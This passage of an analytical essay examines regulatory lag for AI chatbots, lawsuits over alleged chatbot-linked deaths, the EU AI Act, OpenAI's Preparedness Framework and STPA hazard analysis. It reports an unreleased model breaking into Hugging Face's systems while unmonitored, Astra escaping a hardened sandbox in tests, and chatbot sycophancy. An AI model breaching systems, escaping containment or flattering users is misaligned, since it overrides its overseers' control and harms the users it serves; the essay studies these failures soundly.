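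The "pacing problem" is a different difficulty. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, the law professor Gary Marchant (2011) argues that technologies are developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems with outdated rules and others with none. Andrew Askland gives privacy as an example in his introduction to the book containing Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Legislators write rules for current information technology, and companies soon adopt practices that the wording doesn't cover.

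Faster legislation would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators who acted on the day a product launched would still not know what to prohibit.

### Four stages of delay

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's harm appearing and an enforceable rule taking effect. It has four stages:

- Noticing harm: someone connects an injury with the product and says so publicly.
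- Establishing cause: researchers or a court determine whether the product was responsible.
- Making a rule: a legislature or regulator drafts and adopts it.
- Putting it into force: the rule starts to apply, often after a period for companies to prepare.

If each stage begins only when the previous one ends, then:

lag = noticing + establishing cause + making a rule + putting it into force

The stages can overlap. For example, Senator Kefauver had drafted his drug bill before the thalidomide scandal, so Congress needed less time afterwards. Legislators can also make a rule before anyone has established the cause of the harm.

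### Why research trails the products

Establishing cause is particularly slow for digital products. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025), an article in *Science*, begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in 2017. It took nearly five years for a coroner to conclude, in September 2022, that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. Her father had spent years seeking the records, and Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* blames technology companies for much of the delay.

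Conclusions about a whole population are even harder to reach. In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check* (2025), Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, says that in her experience funders pay for research only once concern about a product is widespread, and that collecting good evidence of its long-term effects then takes years. TikTok, meanwhile, had 17.7 million monthly users in the UK, 26% of the population, within two years of its launch there. Companies also often restrict access to their data, so her team has to ask people how long they spend online, which doesn't show what they saw.

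Personalisation adds to the difficulty because two people with the same app may have very different experiences, and a survey can miss a severe effect on a small group. Different research methods also give different results. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. One possible reason is that participants in a trial usually leave a platform while their friends stay on it, so the trial cannot measure the effect of everyone leaving.

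According to a University of Cambridge summary, Orben and Matias see a self-reinforcing cycle. Companies do too little safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. The scientists can't produce strong causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to do the research. Some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research that could provide it. *The risks of industry influence in tech research* raises the related concern that technology companies are a major source of funding for the scientists who study them.

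To break the cycle, Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence". When there is little safety information about a product and no quick way to get it, researchers and policymakers would need less evidence to start testing remedies. They would need even less if the company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. Panels of experts, affected people or members of the public could set the threshold. Orben and Matias also want public registries of reported harms. According to Consumer Reports, their article also suggests a "bad if true" list of unconfirmed but serious harms to help scientists decide what to study first.

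The lower standard applies to testing a remedy, such as a reminder to take a break, and not necessarily to banning a product. A simple calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a break reminder has a B of 9 and a C of 1, and a ban has a B of 9 and a C of 9 (these numbers are invented). The reminder is worth trying if the chance that the harm is real exceeds 10%, while the ban would need a chance above 50%. The formula leaves out the information a test produces, so it understates the case for testing.

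The condition about secrecy also makes sense. When a company withholds its data, outsiders' failure to find harm is only weak evidence that there is none, so p should not fall much. But a lower threshold would not end disagreement about the evidence. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, point out that professional science organisations have examined social media and adolescent mental health and reached different conclusions and recommendations. An expert panel might well divide in the same way.

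Chatbot developers could run such tests more easily than most companies because they already run A/B tests, but they would have to start measuring distress or isolation.

### A timeline for chatbots

The table covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. All the links it lists between chatbots and deaths are allegations.

| Date | Event | Status |
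|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper, La Libre, reports that a man died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai | Widow's allegation |
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, 13, dies in Colorado after using Character.AI | Family's allegation, in a suit of September 2025 |
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, 14, dies in Florida after using Character.AI | Mother's allegation |
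| 22 October 2024 | His mother, Megan Garcia, sues Character Technologies, its founders and Google | Lawsuit |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine, 16, dies in California after using ChatGPT | Parents' allegation |
| 21 May 2025 | A federal judge allows most of Garcia's claims to proceed | Ruling before trial |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| 11 September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots | Inquiry |
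| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, on companion chatbots | New law |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | Law in force |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Lawsuits |
| Mid-October 2026 | The FTC confirms that it has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation |

The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first important test of whether such cases could go ahead. Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", the Free Speech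 Center reports, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

None of this established that the chatbot caused Setzer's death. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. The parties later settled before trial. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory, and a higher court might have disagreed with her.

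In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents allege that ChatGPT is a defective product, partly because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI replied that their son's misuse of the product caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released its sycophantic update, so that version could not have contributed to his death. By early February 2026, a San Francisco judge had grouped the case with about a dozen others for joint handling.

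Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Eight states followed in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to roughly one set of allegations.

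CBS News reported the FTC's subpoenas in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency is looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and has not announced any finding.

More private suits have followed. In late October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that she died as a result (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). On 1 December, KQED still called it an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

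These dates give approximate lengths for three of the four stages.

| Stage | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing harm | 8 months, from Setzer's death to Garcia's suit | 4½ months, from Raine's death to his parents' suit |
| Establishing cause | No finding before the settlement | No finding 15 months after the Raines sued |
| Making a rule | 8½ months, from the introduction of SB 243 in January 2025 to its signing | The same, where SB 243 applies |
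| Putting it into force | 11 weeks | The same |

The California law took effect 22 months after Setzer's death, or 33 months after the Belgian report. Nearly all of that longer lag came after a newspaper had publicised the danger. Juliana Peralta's family did not sue until 22 months after her death, which suggests that noticing harm can take much longer than it did in the Setzer and Raine cases. New York's rules on AI companions had taken effect slightly earlier than California's, on 5 November 2025.

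California passed SB 243 before anyone had established that companion chatbots cause harm. The law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Both measures cost operators little, so acting on incomplete evidence was reasonable. Orben and Matias would presumably have wanted the state to test the measures. Because the law applied to every operator in California at once, researchers will need a comparison group from other states, and they won't have one if companies make the same changes everywhere.

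### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has taken much longer. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, including some forms of manipulation, applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, though the Commission could not fine those developers until a year later.

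The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which include duties to assess and manage risk, were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, it has postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act's rules for hiring and credit scoring took 3 years and 3 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and they will start to apply 3 years and 4 months after that. The total is 6 years and 7 months, compared with 5 years and 3 months under the original timetable. These figures leave out the time spent noticing harm and establishing its cause, because the Act responds to many possible harms and has no single starting point. The high-risk rules also wouldn't cover most companion chatbots, which usually fall outside the listed categories.

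### When delay helps

Some delay is useful. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, because it came 19 months before ChatGPT. Legislators added them during the negotiations. If the EU had adopted the original text within a year, its AI law would have barely addressed the most widely used kind of AI. The Commission justified the postponement partly on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Rules are unlikely to protect many people if companies do not know how to follow them, although postponing the rules also rewards companies that made no preparations.

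Waiting can also show whether a remedy works. Dods Political Intelligence's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* reports that Orben told a UK parliamentary committee there was little evidence yet about what a social media ban for under-16s would achieve. A ban could cut some children off from friends and support. A ban on companion chatbots might likewise take away something that helps a lonely person.

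But delay produces better rules only if someone uses the time to gather evidence. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) want researchers to correct the recurring flaws in studies of social media before they begin many similar studies on AI and young people. If those flaws persist, legislators could wait several years and be no better informed.

### Courts and existing law

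Companies also face legal pressure from general laws that predate AI regulation. In February 2023, before the Belgian report, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. It acted under a privacy law that had applied since 2018. The FTC's power to act against deceptive business practices dates from 1938. Garcia relied on ordinary claims such as negligence and product liability.

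Courts can act quickly when they have a specific request. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer said the court had taken less than one business day to act.

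Lawsuits may also change products without a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. In October 2025, while facing several suits and the FTC's inquiry, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The litigation very probably contributed to both decisions, though the timing doesn't prove that it was the reason for either.

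This weakens the premise considerably, because a developer that expects to be sued has a reason to look for harm even where no statute requires it. However, courts usually need a plaintiff who has already been hurt, or is in obvious danger, and who can connect this with the product. People who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them won't sue. A settlement can end a case before anyone establishes what happened. Even a plaintiff who wins may find the company has little money left. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had filed for bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer.

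Consumer law has another gap, because a company that made no safety promises would be harder to sue for deception than one that did, even if their products were equally dangerous.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman warns that early victories such as Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits could overwhelm the AI industry. Without a verdict, developers can't yet tell how much testing the courts will expect.

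### Who should fill the gap

Developers' own red teams answer to the company, so they would not necessarily be the right substitute even if regulation always came late. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update and the company released it anyway, and Meta's researchers could not make the company publish the results of its 2020 experiment. A larger red team with a wider brief could run into the same problem. Independent evaluators, publicly funded researchers or a registry of reported harms could fill some of the gap, and so could a regulator with the power to demand data before it has decided on any rule.

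Outsiders can examine a product before launch only if the developer gives them access or the law requires it. For now, the developer usually has the unreleased model, the staff who built it and the power to postpone the release. The developer's own assessment is therefore hard to replace before launch. Outsiders become more useful as people start using the product and reporting problems.

The chatbot dates support a limited version of the premise. California legislators acted less than three years after the first widely reported death, which was quick by historical standards. Congress took about 14 years to act on research into car crashes. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by the spring of 2025, before any American state had a law on companion chatbots in force. When adoption is that fast, even a short lag leaves many people exposed, so someone needs to look for social harms before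 launch and in the first months of use. The premise does not justify leaving that job to the developer alone. Nor does it justify abandoning regulation, because late rules still protect later users.

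## What risk-assessment frameworks ask about social context

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published frameworks for assessing the risks of AI, and most mention the people around the system. The frameworks differ in how much an organisation must find out about those people and what it must do if the findings are bad. Some let the organisation go ahead whatever the assessment shows.

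### The main frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means describing what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. One of the risks, "human-AI configuration", includes over-reliance on a chatbot and emotional entanglement with it.

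ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, is also voluntary. It explains how to carry out an impact assessment, which covers how a system could benefit or harm individuals, groups and society, including harm from foreseeable misuse.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. Some organisations, mainly public bodies, providers of public services, lenders and insurers, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to assess "systemic" risks, and they can follow a 2025 code of practice to show that they comply.

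The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections, children and mental well-being, among other things. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These duties cover a chatbot only as part of a service that the European Commission has designated.

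Developers of the most advanced models also write their own "frontier" frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities they will test for and how they will respond if they find them. The table uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the example.

| Framework | What it covers | Who assesses | Consulting affected people | After launch | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
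| NIST framework and profile | Any AI system in its setting | The organisation | Optional | Yes | Advice to stop if the risk is unacceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | A system and its foreseeable uses | The organisation | Optional | Yes | Whatever the organisation's own approval rules say |
| AI Act: risk management | A high-risk system, including foreseeable misuse | The provider | Optional | Yes | The provider must make the risk acceptable before sale, and correct or withdraw the system if problems appear later |
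| AI Act: fundamental rights | One organisation's use of a high-risk system | The organisation using it | Optional | Only if the facts change | The organisation reports the result to the authorities |
| AI Act: code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Optional | Yes | The developer may not proceed until the risk meets its own criteria |
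| Digital Services Act | A platform's design, algorithms and use | The platform, with a yearly outside audit | Optional | Yes, every year | The platform must reduce the risk or face fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| OpenAI's framework | A model's capabilities in three areas | OpenAI, sometimes with outside testers | Outside experts only, at OpenAI's choice | If a product changes or safeguards seem to fail | OpenAI must add safeguards before release or, at the top level, during development |

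None of these frameworks strictly requires an organisation to consult the people it might harm. Under NIST's framework, affected communities should take part in assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates more risk can consult fewer people. The two EU laws mention consultation only in their recitals, which explain the binding articles that follow. The code of practice lists surveys and community consultations among several ways to gather information. In all of these frameworks, consultation is a way to gather evidence, and an organisation may skip it if it thinks it already knows enough. The frameworks give little support to the idea that people have a right to a say in risks they will bear.

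The fundamental-rights assessment comes closest to a sociotechnical approach, because it concerns a particular use. A public hospital that wanted to use a chatbot to sort emergency patients would have to describe which patients the chatbot would affect, how often it would run, how staff would supervise it and how patients could complain. The hospital can also find out more easily than the model's developer whether patients follow the advice and whether anyone steps in when it is wrong. But most companion chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, so nobody has to do an equivalent assessment for them.

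### How OpenAI's thresholds work

OpenAI's framework is narrower, but it says more precisely what a test result leads to. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
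- Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three areas currently meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology, for example, if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then needs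 safeguards during development too, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI starts with automated tests because it releases models too often to study each one at length. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, can accept the results or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or red teaming by experts. The group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

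The framework covers every new frontier model, but it covers an incremental update only if the update is unexpectedly more capable. OpenAI published this version of the framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. That update changed the model's personality more than its abilities, so the framework would probably not have applied to it.

### Whether assessments change decisions

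Risk assessments are useful only if they sometimes change decisions. The best-documented case of this is GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out this rating. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

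OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models write attacks on known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

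OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. It released the model on 3 September and at first limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The assessment therefore seems to have delayed the release and changed its terms.

Another cause was a breach shortly before, when a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI responded by pausing some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in because it had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that depend on measured capability give little protection when the measurement is wrong.

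The Astra case also shows how much discretion a developer keeps. OpenAI itself judged the new safeguards sufficient. In its 2025 framework, it said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it announced a rewrite only on 18 August, 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached that level. Its September statement still applied the 2025 definition of Critical. Revising the rules while a model awaits release makes it easier for a company to reach the conclusion it wants, even when new evidence is a good reason to revise them.

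A regulator can force a decision more directly. In April 2024 TikTok launched a rewards programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the programme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. Because the Act requires companies like TikTok to assess such risks before launch, the Commission had grounds to act before anyone had proved that the programme harmed children.

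Other assessment duties are purely procedural. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency may therefore go ahead with a harmful project once it has studied the harm. The AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment has a similar weakness. The organisation must describe the risks and how it plans to deal with them, but the article that creates the duty doesn't specify which findings would rule out the use.

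Individual cases can't show how often assessments matter. A useful study would record each organisation's plans before its assessment and compare them with what it did afterwards. It would need to cover many products, including those whose assessments found nothing wrong.

### Severe harm or widespread harm

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 specialists from companies, universities and civil society, 98% of whom agreed that AI companies should assess risks before release. Experts disagree about which risks should be able to stop a launch.

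OpenAI says in a footnote that it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is a serious argument. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. No company could spend that much on every possible harm. An organisation that works through NIST's 200 suggested actions may also give a minor documentation gap as much time as a danger to life.

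Thresholds also need to be testable, or a company can always argue that it hasn't crossed them. OpenAI can check whether a model exploits a software flaw, but it would be much harder to agree on a test for damage to public trust, or to show that OpenAI's own product caused the damage.

Critics reply that this leaves widespread but less severe harm without any threshold. Their best example is OpenAI's treatment of persuasion. The first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The 2025 version dropped it, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through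 its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Tests under the old persuasion category would probably not have caught the sycophantic update. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o for persuasion in 2024, it measured how much the model's text changed people's political opinions compared with text by human writers, which is a different problem from flattering someone with delusions. Still, OpenAI could have added other tests of how its models influence people to the category, and the category's rating could block a release.

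The severity of the harm is not the only obstacle. Suppose a chatbot contributed to the death or grave injury of one user in a million each week. (The rate is invented.) With 800 million weekly users, the total would be:

800,000,000 × 0.000001 = 800 people a week

It would pass 2,000 in the third week, which reaches the scale in OpenAI's definition. The risk could still fail other tests. Companion chatbots existed before 2021, so the harm might not count as new, and it would build up slowly enough for the company to change the product. Most importantly, the "measurable" test requires a capability that closely tracks the harm. Harm that depends on how people and a chatbot affect one another often has no such capability behind it, as suggested by the poor match between models' medical knowledge and users' results. The criteria therefore exclude many social harms because of how they arise,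 even when the total harm is large.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar gap. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but the harm must come from a single incident, so separate deaths in different homes would not be added together.

OpenAI does test for lesser harms outside the framework. Separately from the Critical rating, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in difficult conversations about self-harm and in a test of emotional reliance among users under 18. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which, before release, OpenAI had the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations. The share of replies with prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, while the share of prohibited replies on mental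 health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI wrote that the sexual content was still rare and met its "safety bar", but gave no figure for the bar alongside the result.

So OpenAI does have some standard for these harms, but outsiders can't tell from this account what result would have stopped the launch. Small percentages can also still affect many people. At a billion replies a day, again an invented figure, 0.02% would be 200,000 prohibited replies about mental health. Most would presumably injure nobody, but that is far too many to dismiss without checking whether they cause harm.

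OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a wider scope and sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI says the document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties, including those in the EU code of practice, which names the same four risks. The code's manipulation category mainly covers large populations or important decision-makers, so it may not help a lonely teenager. Still, OpenAI's tiers weaken the argument that a company can't set thresholds for influence on people.

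A reasonable compromise would be to halt development only for severe harms and use milder consequences for lesser ones. For instance, a company could announce that it will delay an update if the rate of bad replies to users in distress rises by more than a stated amount. This would be far less burdensome than the controls on Astra. But it would work only for harms the company has thought to measure, and a list of prohibited replies is a poor way to find harms it hasn't thought of.

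### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such harms before they happen. Nancy Leveson, who reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents, developed it on the principle that accidents come from inadequate control as well as broken parts. The analyst starts with the outcomes to prevent and works backwards to how the people and machines in charge could let them happen.

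Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot to anyone aged 13 or over. A separate program, called a safety classifier, checks each message for signs of self-harm. When it finds any, it shows the user a helpline number and alerts a parent. Real products have similar features.

The analysis begins with losses, STPA's term for the harms that the people concerned want to prevent:

- L1: A user dies or suffers serious injury.
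- L2: A user loses friendships, schooling or health through reliance on the chatbot.
- L3: Someone uses a private conversation to hurt the user.

Choosing which losses to list is a moral judgement. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might list only L1, and its analysts would have no reason to consider loneliness or privacy. Teenagers might add losses that their parents would leave out.

Next come the hazards that could lead to those losses:

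- H1: A user is at risk of suicide, and nobody who could help knows.
- H2: The chatbot is displacing a user's sleep, schoolwork or friends, and nobody who could intervene knows.
- H3: A person who might punish or abuse the user can find out what the user told the chatbot.

The analyst has to decide how far the system extends. Teenage loneliness in general is outside the company's control, so it is a condition the app has to handle, not a hazard of the app. The analyst must also decide how much lost sleep or lost time with other people counts as displacement, and families may disagree.

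The third step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can influence whom and what information comes back.

| Controller | What it can do | What information it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Set rules and fine the developer | The developer's yearly count of referrals to crisis services |
| Developer | Change the chatbot, the classifier and the default settings | Ratings, time spent in the app, complaints and the number of alerts |
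| Safety classifier | Show a helpline number and alert a parent | The text of each message |
| Parent | Set time limits and talk to the child | Alerts and the child's behaviour at home |
| User | Stop the conversation or ask someone for help | The chatbot's replies and the user's own feelings |

The regulator's row resembles California's companion-chatbot law, which requires operators to report their crisis referrals every year from July 2027. Each controller acts on its understanding of the situation, and can make a bad decision if that understanding is wrong. The analyst decides whom to include. Adding a school would bring in a teacher who might notice that a pupil was exhausted. If the analyst left out the user because a child can't be expected to control anything, the analysis would miss the chance to help the child recognise the problem.

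In the fourth step, the analyst considers how each control action could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities, which the next table applies mainly to the alert.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The classifier sends no alert about a user who has stopped sleeping and seeing friends | H2 |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | An alert reveals a user's sexuality to a violent parent | H3 |
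| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A parent sees an alert about a suicidal message the next morning | H1 |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A parent sets a time limit and removes it after one quiet week | H2 |

The second row may be the most useful, since a team that thinks of alerts only as a safeguard could easily send more of them and put some children in danger. For this row, the analyst must judge when an action is unsafe. An alert that protects one child may expose another, and the classifier can't determine from a message what the parent is like. The last row uses a time limit because an alert has no duration.

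Finally, the analyst writes causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, a 15-year-old might talk to the chatbot until three in the morning on most nights and no longer see her friends. The chatbot responds kindly, asks about her day and remembers her cat's name. She never mentions self-harm, so the classifier sends no alert, and her parents take the silence as a good sign. The developer sees a loyal user who gives high ratings, and the regulator concludes from the low number of crisis referrals that the app is safe.

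A list of forbidden outputs would miss this hazard because every reply is acceptable. A longer list would help a little. For example, OpenAI trains its models not to encourage relationships that exclude other people, a rule that would cover a chatbot telling the girl she didn't need her friends, but not one that was just pleasant company at three in the morning.

The scenario suggests three remedies. The classifier could detect weeks of late-night use as well as dangerous words. The app could show parents plainly what an alert does not cover. The regulator could ask for evidence about how heavy users are doing, since a low number of referrals may mean that few users are in danger or that the classifier is missing them. STPA doesn't supply probabilities, so deciding which scenarios are likely enough to act on requires a separate judgement.

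STPA's main weakness is that it can produce a long list of things that might go wrong with no indication of which matter most, and two analysts may produce different lists. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques for AI companies. They "strongly recommended" simpler ones such as risk matrices, which compare risks by likelihood and consequence, but only "encouraged" STPA. They were looking for ways to assess catastrophes and excluded techniques that help people perform routine tasks reliably, so they may have undervalued methods for everyday harm. They also advise companies to combine several techniques. For example, the developer of a companion chatbot could use STPA to find harmful scenarios, then study users to learn how common those scenarios are.

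### Sociotechnical alignment as a variable

Flehmig and colleagues think that STPA helps to identify social risks but leaves them out of the calculation that follows. Their remedy is the multiplier mentioned earlier, which they call sociotechnical alignment, or STA. It extends Kaplan and Garrick's formula:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, n

Here fᵢ is the likelihood of scenario sᵢ and cᵢ its consequences. STA is greater than 0 and no more than 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value increases it. It depends on three other scores:

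STA = f(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

The technical score reflects how clearly the AI system and its developers explain its task and limits. The human score covers the operators' competence, knowledge and trust in the system. The organisational score covers safety culture and training. All three must be good for STA to fall below 1, so excellent training can't make up for an organisation that puts speed before safety. Flehmig and colleagues don't specify the function f or the weight each score should have.

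They illustrate the idea with a system for supplying ships with liquid hydrogen fuel. An AI model predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators a chance to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The researchers compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. On a conventional analysis, the additions reduce risk because the system misses fewer leaks. But they could make an accident more likely if operators don't understand the monitor, or if the monitor, the AI and the operators' own experience conflict.

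This warning is sensible. The Therac-25's operators had learned to ignore its error messages because there were so many. But the researchers don't quantify the comparison, and they acknowledge that it doesn't validate the variable. They also accept that the usual formula can already include social factors through the likelihood of each scenario, though they worry that analysts will overlook these factors.

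The upper limit of 2 also looks arbitrary. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people using language models failed to identify the condition about 13 times as often as the models did alone. A multiplier that can at most double the risk could not represent that difference. The comparison is imperfect, because a wrong diagnosis in an experiment is not an injury and Flehmig and colleagues had trained operators in mind, but it suggests that the effect of people on a system can be much larger than the scale allows.

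To set a value for STA, researchers would first need to show that independent assessors give the same workplace similar scores. They would then have to score many workplaces with similar equipment, wait, and compare their accident rates:

STA for a given score = accident rate at workplaces with that score ÷ accident rate at workplaces where STA is taken to be 1

Serious accidents are rare, so this would take a lot of data. If a typical site has one every 100 years, researchers would need 1,000 site-years in each group to expect even ten accidents. They could count near misses instead, but staff at sites with a good safety culture report more of them, so the safest sites might look the most dangerous.

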